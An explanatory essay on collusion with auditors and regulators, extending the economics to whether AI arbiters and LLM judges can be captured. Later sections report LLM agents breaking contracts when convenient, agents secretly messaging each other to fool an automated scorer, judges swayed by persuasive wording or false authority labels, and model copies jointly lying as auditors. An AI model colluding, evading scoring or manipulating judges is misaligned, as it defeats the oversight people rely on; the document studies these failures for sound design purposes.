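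The size of the effect is less certain than its direction because a few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of it. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine. Roughly 30 percent of the plants also failed to file an audit in each of the two years, and honest auditors make no difference at a plant that doesn't let them in. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the net benefit at 6,000 dollars per plant.

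### Which part of the package worked

Every plant in the scheme got every part of it, and there were too few plants to test each part separately. Some parts would probably not have worked alone. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee or return some of it to the mill. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. If mills still chose their auditors, auditors would have a reason to be lenient despite back-checks, because a reputation for leniency brings in business. Random assignment would do little good if the fee did not cover the cost of taking samples.

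Two comparisons give limited evidence about the separate effects. Reported pollution at plants in the scheme had been falling, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation just when the accuracy bonus began. Audit firms also became more accurate at plants under the old rules soon after a back-check on one of their clients. Neither comparison was randomised, so something else could have changed at the same time.

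The accuracy bonus alone probably does not explain the honest sampling. The researchers estimate that an auditor who skipped the work saved about 26,000 rupees per audit but could lose at most 17,500 in bonus pay. Auditors probably also expected to lose their place in the scheme, or their licence, if the back-checks showed them lying.

Duflo and colleagues assigned the auditors to mills and raised the money themselves. In a permanent scheme an official would have to do both, and could take bribes in exchange for favorable assignments. Assigning auditors by public lottery would reduce that risk. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the effects might weaken after two years if the back-checkers began colluding with the auditors.

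### Two auditors who can expose each other

Back-checks depend on a checker who is not colluding with the mill or the auditor. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) assumes such a checker exists. In its model, internal auditors cost nothing but can take bribes, while external auditors are expensive but honest.

Occasional rechecks by an honest outsider make a bribe less attractive to both sides. For example, the low-cost mill gains 2 million rupees from the auditor's silence, and 40 percent of any bribe is lost before it reaches the auditor. If an outsider rechecks half of all reports and exposure costs the mill its whole gain, the mill will pay at most 1 million in advance. The auditor receives 600,000 of that and faces a half chance of exposure, so a penalty of 1.2 million is enough to deter the auditor. If the mill could keep its gain after the auditor's exposure,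 the penalty would have to be 2.4 million. If the outsider rechecked only a quarter of reports, the penalty would have to be 3.6 million, even if exposure cost the mill its whole gain.

Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, drop the assumption of an honest outside auditor. The principal sends two auditors at the same time, and either would take a bribe. Both find proof of the mill's true costs. If their reports differ, the principal knows who lied, because only the truthful auditor can produce the proof. The principal punishes the liar and rewards the other auditor, but pays no reward if the reports match.

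The mill has 2 million to spend, so it can offer each auditor at most 1 million. To keep the numbers simple, suppose nothing is lost on the way this time, and the reward and the penalty are both 1.1 million. Each auditor then faces these results:

| | The other tells the truth | The other lies |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 0 | gain of 1.1 million |
| Lie | loss of 100,000 | gain of 1 million |

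Each auditor earns more by telling the truth, whatever the other does, even though both would be richer if both lied. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. With a single auditor, the board would have to offer the full 2 million for honesty and would gain nothing from the report. With two, the reward only has to be slightly more than half that, and the board never pays it because neither auditor lies, though it does have to pay a second salary.

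### Sending the second auditor only sometimes

Kofman and Lawarrée suspect that such schemes are rare because of the second auditor's salary. In their model, it doesn't work to save money by sending the second auditor to only some of the mills and raising the penalty to compensate, even if the penalty is unlimited. If each auditor expects the others to take bribes, nobody expects exposure, so the size of the penalty doesn't matter.

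Suppose the board sends a second auditor after half of the reports that clear a mill, offers a reward of 1.7 million for exposing a lie, and never tells auditors whether they are first or second. If everyone takes bribes, an auditor who refuses has a one in three chance of being second and earning the reward. Any bribe above about 570,000 is therefore worth taking, and the mill can afford up to about 1.33 million each time. Always telling the second auditor that they are second doesn't help either. That auditor will want 1.7 million, which the mill can pay, and the first will then accept almost nothing because there is no danger of being exposed.

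The board can stop the bribes by telling the second auditor only some of the time that another auditor came first. The board never sends a second auditor after an honest report, so an auditor who has been told knows the first report was a lie and won't stay silent for less than the 1.7 million reward. The mill can't tell whether the auditor has been told.

Suppose the board tells half of the second auditors that they are second and sets the penalty at 4.5 million. If all uninformed auditors take the bribe, each has an 80 percent chance of being first. Refusing gives an uninformed auditor a 20 percent chance of the reward, worth 340,000 on average. Accepting brings a 20 percent chance of the penalty, which costs 900,000 on average. The auditor will therefore want a bribe of at least 1.24 million. But the mill has a one-in-four chance of meeting an auditor who knows, so it expects to keep only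 1.5 million before bribes. Since it has to pay 1.25 bribes on average, it can't offer more than 1.2 million for each, and the deal falls through.

The margin is thin, and it depends on auditors making this calculation and believing that the board really holds its lottery. Kofman and Lawarrée describe the failure of the simpler schemes as a knife-edge result, because a reward above 2 million would also stop the bribes. They recommend the idea for organisations that cannot bring in outsiders, such as the American tax service, which may not release tax returns outside the Treasury Department.

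A board can also test an auditor without using a second auditor. Duflo and colleagues describe a 2012 proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which the principal randomly changes something the supervisor ought to notice and sees whether the supervisor reports it. For example, the board could have a plant release a known amount of dye on the day of the audit.

A principal can also put an overseer above the supervisor instead of adding a second supervisor at the same level. *Redundant Bureaucracy or Efficient Supervision* (Xiong 2022) compares the two arrangements when both the supervisor and the overseer can take bribes. In the model, the principal has to pay the overseer for confirming that an empty report is honest, and a weak supervisor files many empty reports. If favours lose 40 percent of their value each time they change hands, an overseer is worth having only when the supervisor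 finds evidence in more than 37.5 percent of the cases where it exists. Adding another supervisor at the same level always helps in the model, because each can find what the other missed, but this result depends on the assumption that supervisors will work without pay when they find no evidence.

### Dividing what the supervisors know

Laffont and Martimort, in *Separation of Regulators against Collusive Behavior* (1999), show that splitting tasks and information among several regulators can protect against capture because it leaves each of them with less discretion. This protection doesn't rely on regulators contradicting each other, as two auditors who see the same evidence can. Kofman and Lawarrée summarise the reasoning of an earlier draft of the paper as increasing returns to information, meaning that a regulator who knows twice as much may have more than twice as much to sell.

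Suppose a mill's costs are low for two reasons, its machines and its dyes. If the board learns of neither, the mill keeps 2 million rupees. If the board learns of one, the mill keeps 400,000, and if it learns of both, the mill keeps nothing. Favours again lose 40 percent of their value in transfer. The table shows the bonus needed to get all the evidence disclosed.

| Evidence found | One regulator for both | Two regulators, in total |
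|---|---|---|
| On machines and dyes | 1.2 million | 480,000 |
| On one of them | 960,000 | 240,000 |

The regulator who has proof about the machines doesn't know what the other regulator has found about the dyes. Silence about the machines is worth 1.6 million to the mill if the dyes stay secret, but only 400,000 if they don't. To be sure the mill will agree, the regulator can't ask for more than 400,000. Only 240,000 of that would reach the regulator, and the board can match that amount cheaply.

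Laffont and Martimort's result holds as long as regulators make only "safe" offers, which the firm would accept whatever its characteristics. Without that condition, the example would fail. A regulator would lose nothing by demanding 1.6 million, because if the mill refused, the regulator could still disclose the proof and collect the bonus. The safe offer makes sense if a mill that refuses is likely to complain and the complaint would seriously harm the regulator. Dividing regulators is therefore more promising where firms have somewhere to report a demand for money.

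### When the supervisors collude with each other

All of this assumes that the supervisors don't collude with each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, two auditors who trust each other can jointly demand 2 million from the mill, split it and file the same lie. To outbid the mill, the board would have to pay the pair 2 million for the truth, the same as it would have paid one auditor, plus a second salary. If the regulators for machines and dyes share what they know, they both learn the full stake, and the board is back to paying 1.2 million.

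The pair could make money by staging an exposure if the reward for reporting a lie is larger than the penalty for telling one. One would lie, the other would report it, and they would share the difference. The board should therefore keep the penalty above the reward.

Kofman and Lawarrée note that the principal has to prevent the two auditors from communicating, and that collusion becomes more likely if the game is repeated. They think a government or a large company can manage this by drawing auditors from a large pool. It would be harder in a small profession where the same people keep checking each other. The Gujarat experiment avoided part of the problem because the colleges that did the back-checks never audited the same class of plants as the private firms. A firm therefore could not reward a college for a lenient check by going easy on the college's work later.

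Supervisors who want different things should also find it harder to agree on a lie. *The Internal Organization of Government* (Tirole, 1993) describes public enterprises that answer to two ministries. A "spending ministry" shares the firm's technical outlook and treats it gently, but if the firm runs a large deficit, control passes to the finance ministry, which cares mainly about the budget. Tirole argues that the firm behaves better because it fears this change. The arrangement should make the friendly ministry less worth capturing, since it can't protect the firm when protection matters most. Tirole adds that competing advocates of particular causes can bring out information that one neutral body would have less reason to look for. But a ministry with a narrow cause will pursue it too far if nobody strong enough opposes it.

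### Secret pay

The board can also keep the same number of auditors and make it harder for the mill to know what bribe to offer. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) studies a principal who sets the monitor's incentives at random and tells only the monitor what they are. This is close to von Negenborn and Pollrich's secret bonus.

Suppose a polluting mill will lose 1 million rupees if an auditor reports it. Each auditor earns a premium over what other jobs pay and will lose that premium by hiding a breach, so the premium is the smallest bribe an auditor will take. The mill makes one offer.

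| Auditor's premium | Mill's loss if it offers almost nothing | Mill's loss if it offers 500,000 | Average premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 for everyone | 1 million | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 0 or 500,000, equally likely and secret | 500,000 on average | 500,000 | 250,000 |

With the secret premium, the mill can offer a bribe that every auditor would accept, which overpays half of them, or it can offer next to nothing and have half of its deals fail. Pollution costs the mill 500,000 either way, the same as with the uniform premium, but the board spends half as much on premiums. With many premium levels instead of two, the average premium could fall to about 153,000 without making pollution any cheaper for the mill.

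The scheme works only if the auditors' premiums stay secret. If an auditor with a high premium can prove it with a payslip, the mill will pay 500,000 to those who show one and almost nothing to the rest. Pollution then costs the mill 250,000 on average, no more than if every auditor openly earned a premium of 250,000. The mill must also be the one making the offer, because an auditor who can set the price will ask for nearly the whole million, whatever the premium is.

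Ortner and Chassang find that whether random pay is best depends on what the two sides already don't know about each other. Suppose seven auditors in ten dislike corruption so much that they would refuse any bribe below 500,000, while the other three would accept anything, and the mill can't tell them apart. With no premium, pollution costs the mill 500,000. An open premium of 250,000 for everyone raises that to 750,000. A secret lottery between 0 and 500,000 costs the board just as much but raises the mill's cost only to 675,000, because auditors with both scruples and a high premium now refuse far more firmly than they need to.

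A board is unlikely to know how many of its auditors have such scruples. The published version, *Making corruption harder*, therefore offers a way to judge a change in pay using only the monitors' unverified reports. This makes the idea more practical than it first appears, though a board would still have to explain to its staff why people with the same job earn such different amounts.

### Rotation

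Side deals depend on both sides expecting to meet again, so a principal can weaken them by rotating supervisors. In the earlier example of the mill that owes its auditor a favour, the board needed a bonus of 1.08 million rupees to keep the auditor honest if the mill expected nine more years with the auditor, but only 600,000 rupees if it expected one more year.

Each move costs money because a new auditor has to learn how the mill works. Suppose this training costs 300,000. That is 30,000 a year if auditors stay ten years on average, and 150,000 a year if they stay two. Moving auditors every two years therefore costs an extra 120,000 a year, but saves 480,000 whenever the board has to pay the bonus. The moves are worth making if the auditor finds something to disclose more often than one year in four.

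Duflo and colleagues think the work of learning a client's books could justify assigning financial auditors for longer than a year. Congress considered requiring public companies to rotate their auditors when it wrote the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favour, but Congress did not adopt the requirement.

Gujarat's rules already barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and this limit was in force while auditors were falsely clearing 29 percent of readings. This doesn't show what rotation achieves, because the audits might have been even worse without the limit, but it suggests that rotation is weak if the plant picks the replacement. An auditor who has to leave one plant can take a reputation for leniency to the next, and so has a reason to please a client even if they will never work together again. Random assignment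 removed that reason in the experiment.

A replacement can also uncover what the previous supervisor hid. Tirole argues that laws stopping a government from binding its successors have well-known drawbacks but let a later government correct bad policies, including those adopted because an industry had captured the earlier one. Similarly, an auditor who knows that a stranger will soon check the same accounts takes a larger risk by lying. The risk is smaller if the new auditor also expects to be replaced and doesn't want to start a custom of exposing predecessors, so a company's board has reason to pay new auditors for finding old lies.

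## Whether an AI arbiter can be captured

Bonuses, bonds and rotation guard against a supervisor who might take a bribe. Some agreements need no supervisor because software makes the payments automatically. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let AI agents sign such agreements in simulated games.

### A contract nobody can break

The agents in these games learn by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as they can. In the game Cleanup, they earn reward by eating apples, which grow only while a nearby river is fairly clean. Cleaning the river earns nothing, so selfish agents leave it to others. A contract is a rule that moves reward from one agent to another depending on what happens in the game. For instance, an agent that wants to eat apples can offer a fixed amount of reward for each piece of waste another agent removes. One agent proposes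 the contract, and any of the others can veto it.

The prisoner's dilemma is a simpler case. Two agents each lose 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other loses 3. Each agent therefore gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. If a contract makes a defector pay the other agent 1.5, each agent does 0.5 worse by defecting than by cooperating, so both sign and cooperate.

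Christoffersen and colleagues proved that selfish agents in equilibrium reach the largest possible total reward, provided they can observe everything in the game and contracts can be detailed enough and payments large enough. The proof requires a single agent to propose the contract, and that agent receives the whole gain. In experiments with two, four and eight agents, contracts combined with a special training method produced more total reward than separate training. The exception was a two-agent game with so much space that the agents rarely got in each other's way.

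The game transfers the reward automatically, so no agent can refuse to pay and there is nobody to bribe. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies a similar idea to real transactions. Software called the Airlock holds the money until the job is done, and an AI agent can act only through tools that the contract provides, backing its actions with proofs that a machine can check. But some clauses need a judgment that no formula can supply, such as whether a hotel suits a family. When the parties are AI agents that work quickly and cheaply, another AI system will often make that judgment.

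The parties can't rely on each other's good faith alone. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that current agents built on large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) broke their contracts when it suited them. The paper concludes that an economy of such agents will need institutional incentives, and leaves arbitration to future work.

### What changes when the enforcer can be wrong

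Suppose an arbiter replaces the game's automatic payments in the prisoner's dilemma. It convicts a defector with probability *d* and wrongly convicts a cooperator with probability *f*. If the fine is *F*, cooperating is better when

(*d* − *f*) · *F* > 1.

The automatic version convicts every defector and no cooperators (*d* = 1 and *f* = 0), so any fine above 1 is enough. An arbiter that convicts 80 percent of defectors and 20 percent of cooperators needs a fine above 1.67, so the original fine of 1.5 is too small.

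Suppose one party wins the arbiter over, and the arbiter drops half of the convictions it would have made against that party. The party's chance of conviction falls to 40 percent if it defects and 10 percent if it cooperates, so the fine has to double to 3.33. If both parties cooperate, the other party can expect to pay 0.67 in fines for false convictions and receive only 0.33, so it loses a third of what it gained by signing.

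The arrangement does have one advantage over the Gujarat audits. When a mill paid for a clean report, the people downstream had no part in the deal. Here the fine goes to the other party, so that party has as much to gain from a conviction as the accused has from an acquittal, and it will be watching. This protects the weaker party only if the two are about equally good at watching and arguing. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) had LLM agents negotiate their own terms and found that they performed poorly in asymmetric settings.

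### Would an AI arbiter make a deal?

In Tirole's model of collusion, the supervisor wants money, can talk to the agent and can rely on the agent to pay. None of these conditions is certain to hold for an AI system.

Cash is useful to a language model only if the model has goals that cash would serve, and whether a given model has such goals is an open question. But a party could also influence the arbiter through ratings, if the firm that trains it uses the parties' ratings to decide which behaviour to reinforce. A company with 200 disputes a year would then supply 200 ratings, while each of its customers would supply one. Training could make the arbiter steadily more favourable to the company even if the arbiter has no goals and nobody proposes a deal, which would be capture in the broad sense but not collusion.

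It is hard to stop an arbiter and the parties from communicating, because the arbiter has to read what they submit and they have to read its verdict. AI agents can also find channels that nobody intended. In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skill of tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that roughly 1,200 of them had discovered a way to leave each other messages in a shared software store. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files and divided up the work, and some risked failing their own task to get information for the others. The incident shows that AI agents can cooperate without instruction, but it does not show a supervisor being captured, because the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer that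 took no part in the scheme.

An AI arbiter may be poorly suited to a deal that depends on promises. If one running copy of a model hears a single case and then shuts down, it cannot collect a favour later. Similarly, a mill that expected no further years with its auditor could not credibly promise anything. However, the parties can see how the same model decided earlier cases, so a model can acquire a reputation even if no copy retains any memory.

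Automatic contracts could also make corrupt promises more reliable. An auditor can't sue a mill for an unpaid bribe, but software that can commit to a legitimate payment may also be able to commit to a bribe. Tirole's assumption that the parties always honour their side contracts, which is doubtful for people, might then hold for machines. For now, the finding that LLM agents break contracts when convenient suggests that they would break corrupt ones too.

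A supervisor may also favour an agent without any payment or promise, because the two share interests or habits. Researchers have tested this condition the most.

A party that wants a false verdict can therefore try to get one in three ways: by influencing the model's judgment, by winning over the firm that trains or runs the model, or by controlling the evidence the model sees. Most published experiments concern the model's judgment.

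### Does a model favour its own kind?

Developers already use language models as judges on a large scale, mostly to grade other models' answers. If a model preferred its own answers, an arbiter might favour a party whose AI agent ran on the same model.

Self-preference bias is hard to test for because a strong model may choose its own answer when that answer is better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to separate bias from quality. They had 20 models answer 100 requests, and two other models scored the answers out of 10. Each of the 20 then chose between its own answer and another with nearly the same score, seeing each pair in both orders. As a baseline, they measured how often the model consistently picked a given answer when neither was its own.

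Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed almost no bias. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat consistently chose its own answer in 74 percent of the pairs, against a baseline of 43 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19 percent, against a baseline of 42 percent. The method relies on two models to decide which answers are equally good. Human experts checked pairs that the researchers had picked for being hard, and agreed with the models' sorting in about 80 percent of them.

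*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200, repeating the task 30 times, and then rated all the selections on a seven-point scale without being told which model had made each one. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. But some models made better selections, and two judges gave nearly everything the same marks. The overall preference disappeared once the analysis accounted for both.

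They then told the judges where each selection came from, sometimes falsely. Selections labelled "your own selection" averaged about 4.9, and those labelled as another language model's averaged about 4.5, regardless of who had made them. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own.

The results of the two studies differ on whether models favour their own work when they judge it blind, perhaps because one study used written answers and the other did not. Together, the results give little support to the idea that models of the same kind generally favour one another. The difference of 0.4 points on a seven-point scale is modest, but it could decide a close case, and it came from a claim about identity that had nothing to do with merit.

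### Deference to authority and confidence

A claim of expertise has a similar effect. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, chose between two answers to a question, one labeled "expert" and the other "unknown". When the researchers swapped the labels, the share of cases in which the model preferred the first answer changed by 18 percentage points. With "human" in place of "expert", the change was 7 points. The judges' written explanations almost never mentioned the labels, so someone who checked an arbiter's stated reasons would probably miss this influence.

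In *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), models answered questions from three collections, one about ethics, after seeing opinions attributed to human experts, friends or other language models. The opinions were no more likely to be right than wrong. Models moved further toward an opinion when it was attributed to experts than when the same opinion was attributed to either of the other sources. Larger unanimous groups had a stronger effect. Deferring to the experts helped when they happened to be right and otherwise did harm.

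More capable judges that investigate for themselves are not immune either. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two judges that used software tools to check whether an AI agent had moved a database correctly. Both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but the one that had also received a false preliminary assessment from a supposed expert failed the agent anyway. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues in which judges marked down answers that expressed uncertainty. An arbiter that did the same would penalise a party for admitting what it did not know.

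These experiments mostly attach a label to an answer, whereas in a dispute two parties make competing claims and each can challenge the other's credentials. *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict* (2026) argues that disputes need separate study because a claimant's role can signal need as well as credibility. The 18-point figure is therefore a poor guide to how often an arbiter would decide a real case wrongly, although some bias of this kind would probably remain.

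### Persuasion

An arbiter has to be open to argument. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which tests models on legal questions, points out that a judge who never changes their mind is a bad judge, and so is one who always agrees with the best advocate. A change of verdict after a good argument is therefore no evidence of a defect, but a change after an argument that adds nothing is.

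Mathematics is a fairly clean test because persuasive wording cannot make a wrong solution right. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) added such wording to solutions to six sets of math problems and had 14 LLM judges score them. All 14 were susceptible, and they frequently scored incorrect solutions too high.

An explanation can sway an AI judge even if it isn't written to manipulate. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested judges that assess answers to questions about images, changing only the explanation that accompanied each answer. On average, ordinary plausible explanations shifted the judgments about as much as deliberate persuasion did. This matters for an arbiter because AI agents can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything they have done.

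This kind of susceptibility resembles cultural capture more than bribery, so rewarding honest reports would do little to fix it. It becomes capture if it consistently benefits the same parties, for instance because they can afford more capable advocates. If both sides persuade equally well, the arbiter may make more errors without consistently favoring either side.

Human arbiters would have the same problem. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The humans included 56 elite debaters, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. They moved opinions by 8.3 points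 compared with a conversation about something else. The AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the humans did.

The advantage seems to come from the amount of information AI systems can supply. They wrote 294 words per reply on average, almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to human speed and length, the AI did no better than debaters who had practised against it. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for a charity.

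The people in these conversations were members of the public who had no evidence to examine and heard no opposing advocate. A trained arbiter who hears both sides should be harder to persuade. But if one party has a much better AI system than the other, a human arbiter may protect the weaker party no better than an AI arbiter would.

### The firm behind the model

The existing theories cover the second route, because the firm that trains or runs an arbiter consists of people who want money. The firm chooses the model, writes its instructions and decides when to update it. A party could reward the firm with fees, future business or jobs, as a mill can reward an auditor.

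The difference is scale. Suppose each of the company's 200 disputes a year is worth 20,000 dollars. With 200 independent human arbiters, the company would have to corrupt each one separately, to gain at most 20,000 dollars a case. If one model hears all the cases, changing its instructions so that the company wins another 5 percent of them is worth 200,000 dollars a year. The company needs only one side deal, and perhaps only a few people at the firm would know about it.

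The customers lose the same 200,000 dollars, but each loses only 1,000 dollars on average, and an honest arbiter could easily have reached the same verdict in any one case. Like the ten million consumers in the example of Stigler's market, they have little reason to investigate.

The firm can be captured without receiving a payment. If it also sells the AI agents that sign the agreements, it supervises its own product, and verdicts that favour those agents make them more attractive to buyers. If the arbiter's income depends on the parties choosing it, the firm can be lenient to the parties that bring most of the cases without discussing it with them. The Office of Thrift Supervision had a similar reason to please the savings banks whose fees funded it.

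So far, the evidence that this happens comes from human institutions such as that agency and the Gujarat audit firms, not from AI arbiters. But the incentives don't depend on whether the supervisor is human or an AI. A firm can also accidentally capture its own arbiter by keeping whichever version its largest customers complain about least.

### The evidence the arbiter sees

An arbiter that nobody can persuade or bribe still depends on the evidence it receives. If an AI agent or the company that operates it keeps the only record of what the agent did, it can leave out the part that shows a breach.

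In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose the arbiter judges every record it receives correctly, but a defector can remove every trace of half its breaches. The arbiter then convicts in only half the cases of defection, so the fine must be above 2 instead of 1 to deter it. The other party is no better off than if an arbiter with complete records had taken bribes to overlook half the breaches. Offering the arbiter a bonus wouldn't help, because it has no evidence of the hidden breaches to disclose.

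The distinction between hard and soft information is especially important for an AI arbiter. A party's own account of events is soft information, however detailed it is, and an AI agent can write a long and consistent one with almost no effort. A record that the party could not alter is much harder information. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, the agent can act on the world only through the contract's tools, so the Airlock can observe the agent's actions directly.

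A judge with good evidence can still reach the wrong verdict. In the database example, the judge had hard evidence that every row had arrived but gave more weight to a false opinion. Securing the records closes the third route but doesn't protect the model's judgment.

### Why many copies count for less than their number

Taking a vote among several models can offer some protection. If nine judges each had a 70 percent chance of being right and made their mistakes independently, a majority would be right about 90 percent of the time. The gain is much smaller when the judges make the same mistakes.

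Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven model families. They judged how pairs of sentences related to each other, for example whether one contradicted the other, and 100 people had labelled each pair. A standard formula converts the overlap in errors into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) · *r*)

where *k* is the number of judges and *r* the average correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0 means that one judge's mistakes say nothing about another's, and 1 means that they always fail together. On the main set of 1,000 items the correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges counted as about 2.2.

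The panel was right on 72.0 percent of the items, and its best member was right on 71.8 percent. All nine members were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong about one time in eleven.

Newer and better models may make more strongly correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges on picking the better answer in each of 400 pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were right about 92 percent of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Ten judges built from five smaller models, each run with two different sets of instructions, had an error correlation of about 0.21 on a larger set of pairs.

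| Correlation between errors | Effective votes of 3 judges | Effective votes of 9 judges | Limit for any number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3 | 9 | none |
| 0.21 (smaller models, Hossain and colleagues) | 2.1 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| 0.39 (nine models, Kohli) | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.56 (three leading models, Hossain and colleagues) | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 1 (always the same errors) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

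These figures measure how much independent information a panel contains and do not directly predict its accuracy. A majority vote of the three leading models was right on 93.3 percent of the 400 pairs, slightly above the models' average. On a second set of 300 pairs, about the safety of answers, the vote was right 68 percent of the time, below the models' average of 71 percent.

The same thing happens with legal questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but the vote did not always select it.

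All these panels combined models that differ in some way. Copies of a single model should share more errors. The nearest evidence comes from two judges that Hossain and colleagues trained from the same model with different random starting points. Their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, and the second judge added only 0.11 effective votes to the panel. Exact copies that receive the same evidence and choose their words without randomness would give the same verdict every time, so a thousand of them would count as one vote.

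Copies of an AI arbiter would share loyalties as well as errors. If training has made one copy favour a certain kind of party, it has made them all do so, and an argument that misleads one will probably mislead the rest. Replacing one copy with another therefore does not bring in an independent arbiter that might expose what the last one hid.

Using copies of one model as auditors would also undermine Kofman and Lawarrée's prisoner's dilemma, in which two auditors stay honest because each can profit by exposing the other. Two copies with the same information would tend to make the same choice, so neither would expose the other. Either both would tell the truth and gain nothing, or both would lie and, in the earlier example, gain 1 million rupees each. A model that acted to maximize its gain, and took into account that its copy would choose as it did, would lie.

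## Designing an arbiter for powerful AI agents

Extra copies of a model add little protection, so whether an AI arbiter is trustworthy depends mostly on the arrangements around the model. These include how much is at stake in each ruling, where the evidence comes from, who picks and pays the arbiter, and what happens after a bad ruling.

Suppose two companies let their AI agents sign a contract under which a company in breach pays the other 1,000,000 dollars. An AI arbiter run by an outside firm decides whether there was a breach. A guilty company would pay up to 1,000,000 for an acquittal. By Laffont and Tirole's no-bribe condition, whoever controls the arbiter must gain at least

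1,000,000 / (1 + λ_f)

from an honest ruling. If favours lose half their value on the way, λ_f is 1 and the firm must gain 500,000. If λ_f is 0.1, it must gain about 909,000. The second figure is the safer one to plan for, because a company can reward the firm at little loss by overpaying for something else it sells.

Nobody would pay a bonus of 909,000 to settle a dispute over 1,000,000. The designer therefore has to make a false ruling less valuable or harder to deliver, or give the firm something to lose.

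### Putting less on each ruling

In Laffont and Tirole's model, Congress protects itself partly by reducing what the firm can gain from colluding with the regulator. The two companies can similarly reduce the gain from corrupting the arbiter by giving it better evidence, because an arbiter that catches more breaches can deter them with a smaller penalty. If a breach is worth 400,000 and the arbiter catches 40 percent of breaches, the penalty has to be 1,000,000, ignoring false convictions. If it catches 80 percent, 500,000 is enough.

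They can also divide the contract into 100 deliveries, each with its own ruling and a penalty of 10,000.

| Arrangement | Gain needed if λ_f = 1 | Gain needed if λ_f = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One ruling on 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 909,000 |
| One ruling on 500,000, with better evidence | 250,000 | 455,000 |
| 100 rulings on 10,000 each, same arbiter | 500,000 in total | 909,000 in total |
| 100 rulings on 10,000 each, unconnected arbiters | 5,000 each | 9,100 each |

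Splitting does nothing if one arbiter decides all 100 cases, because the company can buy every ruling in a single deal. The same is true if the arbiters are 100 copies of one model, or 100 different models run by one firm. With unconnected arbiters, the bribes still add up to about 909,000, but the company needs 100 secret deals. If each arbiter has a 1 percent chance of reporting the offer, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will. An arbiter that takes the bribe can corrupt only one ruling.

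Splitting only works if the contract really divides into parts. A penalty of 10,000 won't stop a company that can gain 400,000 from one decisive breach, such as copying the other company's trade secrets. If all 100 cases depend on the meaning of the same clause and later arbiters follow the first ruling, that ruling decides nearly the whole stake.

Small rulings are also expensive. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large private dispute-resolution provider, has offered an "AI arbitrator" since November 2025. It drafts awards in two-party construction disputes that need no live witnesses, and a human arbitrator makes the decision. Under the AAA's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), a claimant pays $2,500 to file, so filing 100 separate cases would cost $250,000. According to Akin Gump's *International Arbitration*, the AAA expects a typical low-value case to take 30 to 45 days,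 down from 60 to 75. Keeping to low-value cases also limits what a party would pay to win any one award.

### Evidence that neither side can bury

Tirole's supervisor was useful because it could hide evidence but not forge it. AI agents can easily produce evidence of this kind. In June 2026 the American Arbitration Association and the software company Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol, a standard for recording the terms on which AI agents trade. According to the association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, software computes a cryptographic fingerprint from the exact terms and attaches it to the payment, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. If one side later alters its copy, the fingerprint no longer matches. A matching fingerprint proves what the two sides agreed to, but not what they did afterwards.

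*Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) proposes that AI agents sign records of their behaviour. A database stores the records in batches, and a fingerprint of each batch goes on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to rewrite. In a dispute, a short calculation called a Merkle proof shows that a record belonged to its batch and has not changed since. But an agent can leave an action out of its records, so the proposal adds incentives to submit records.

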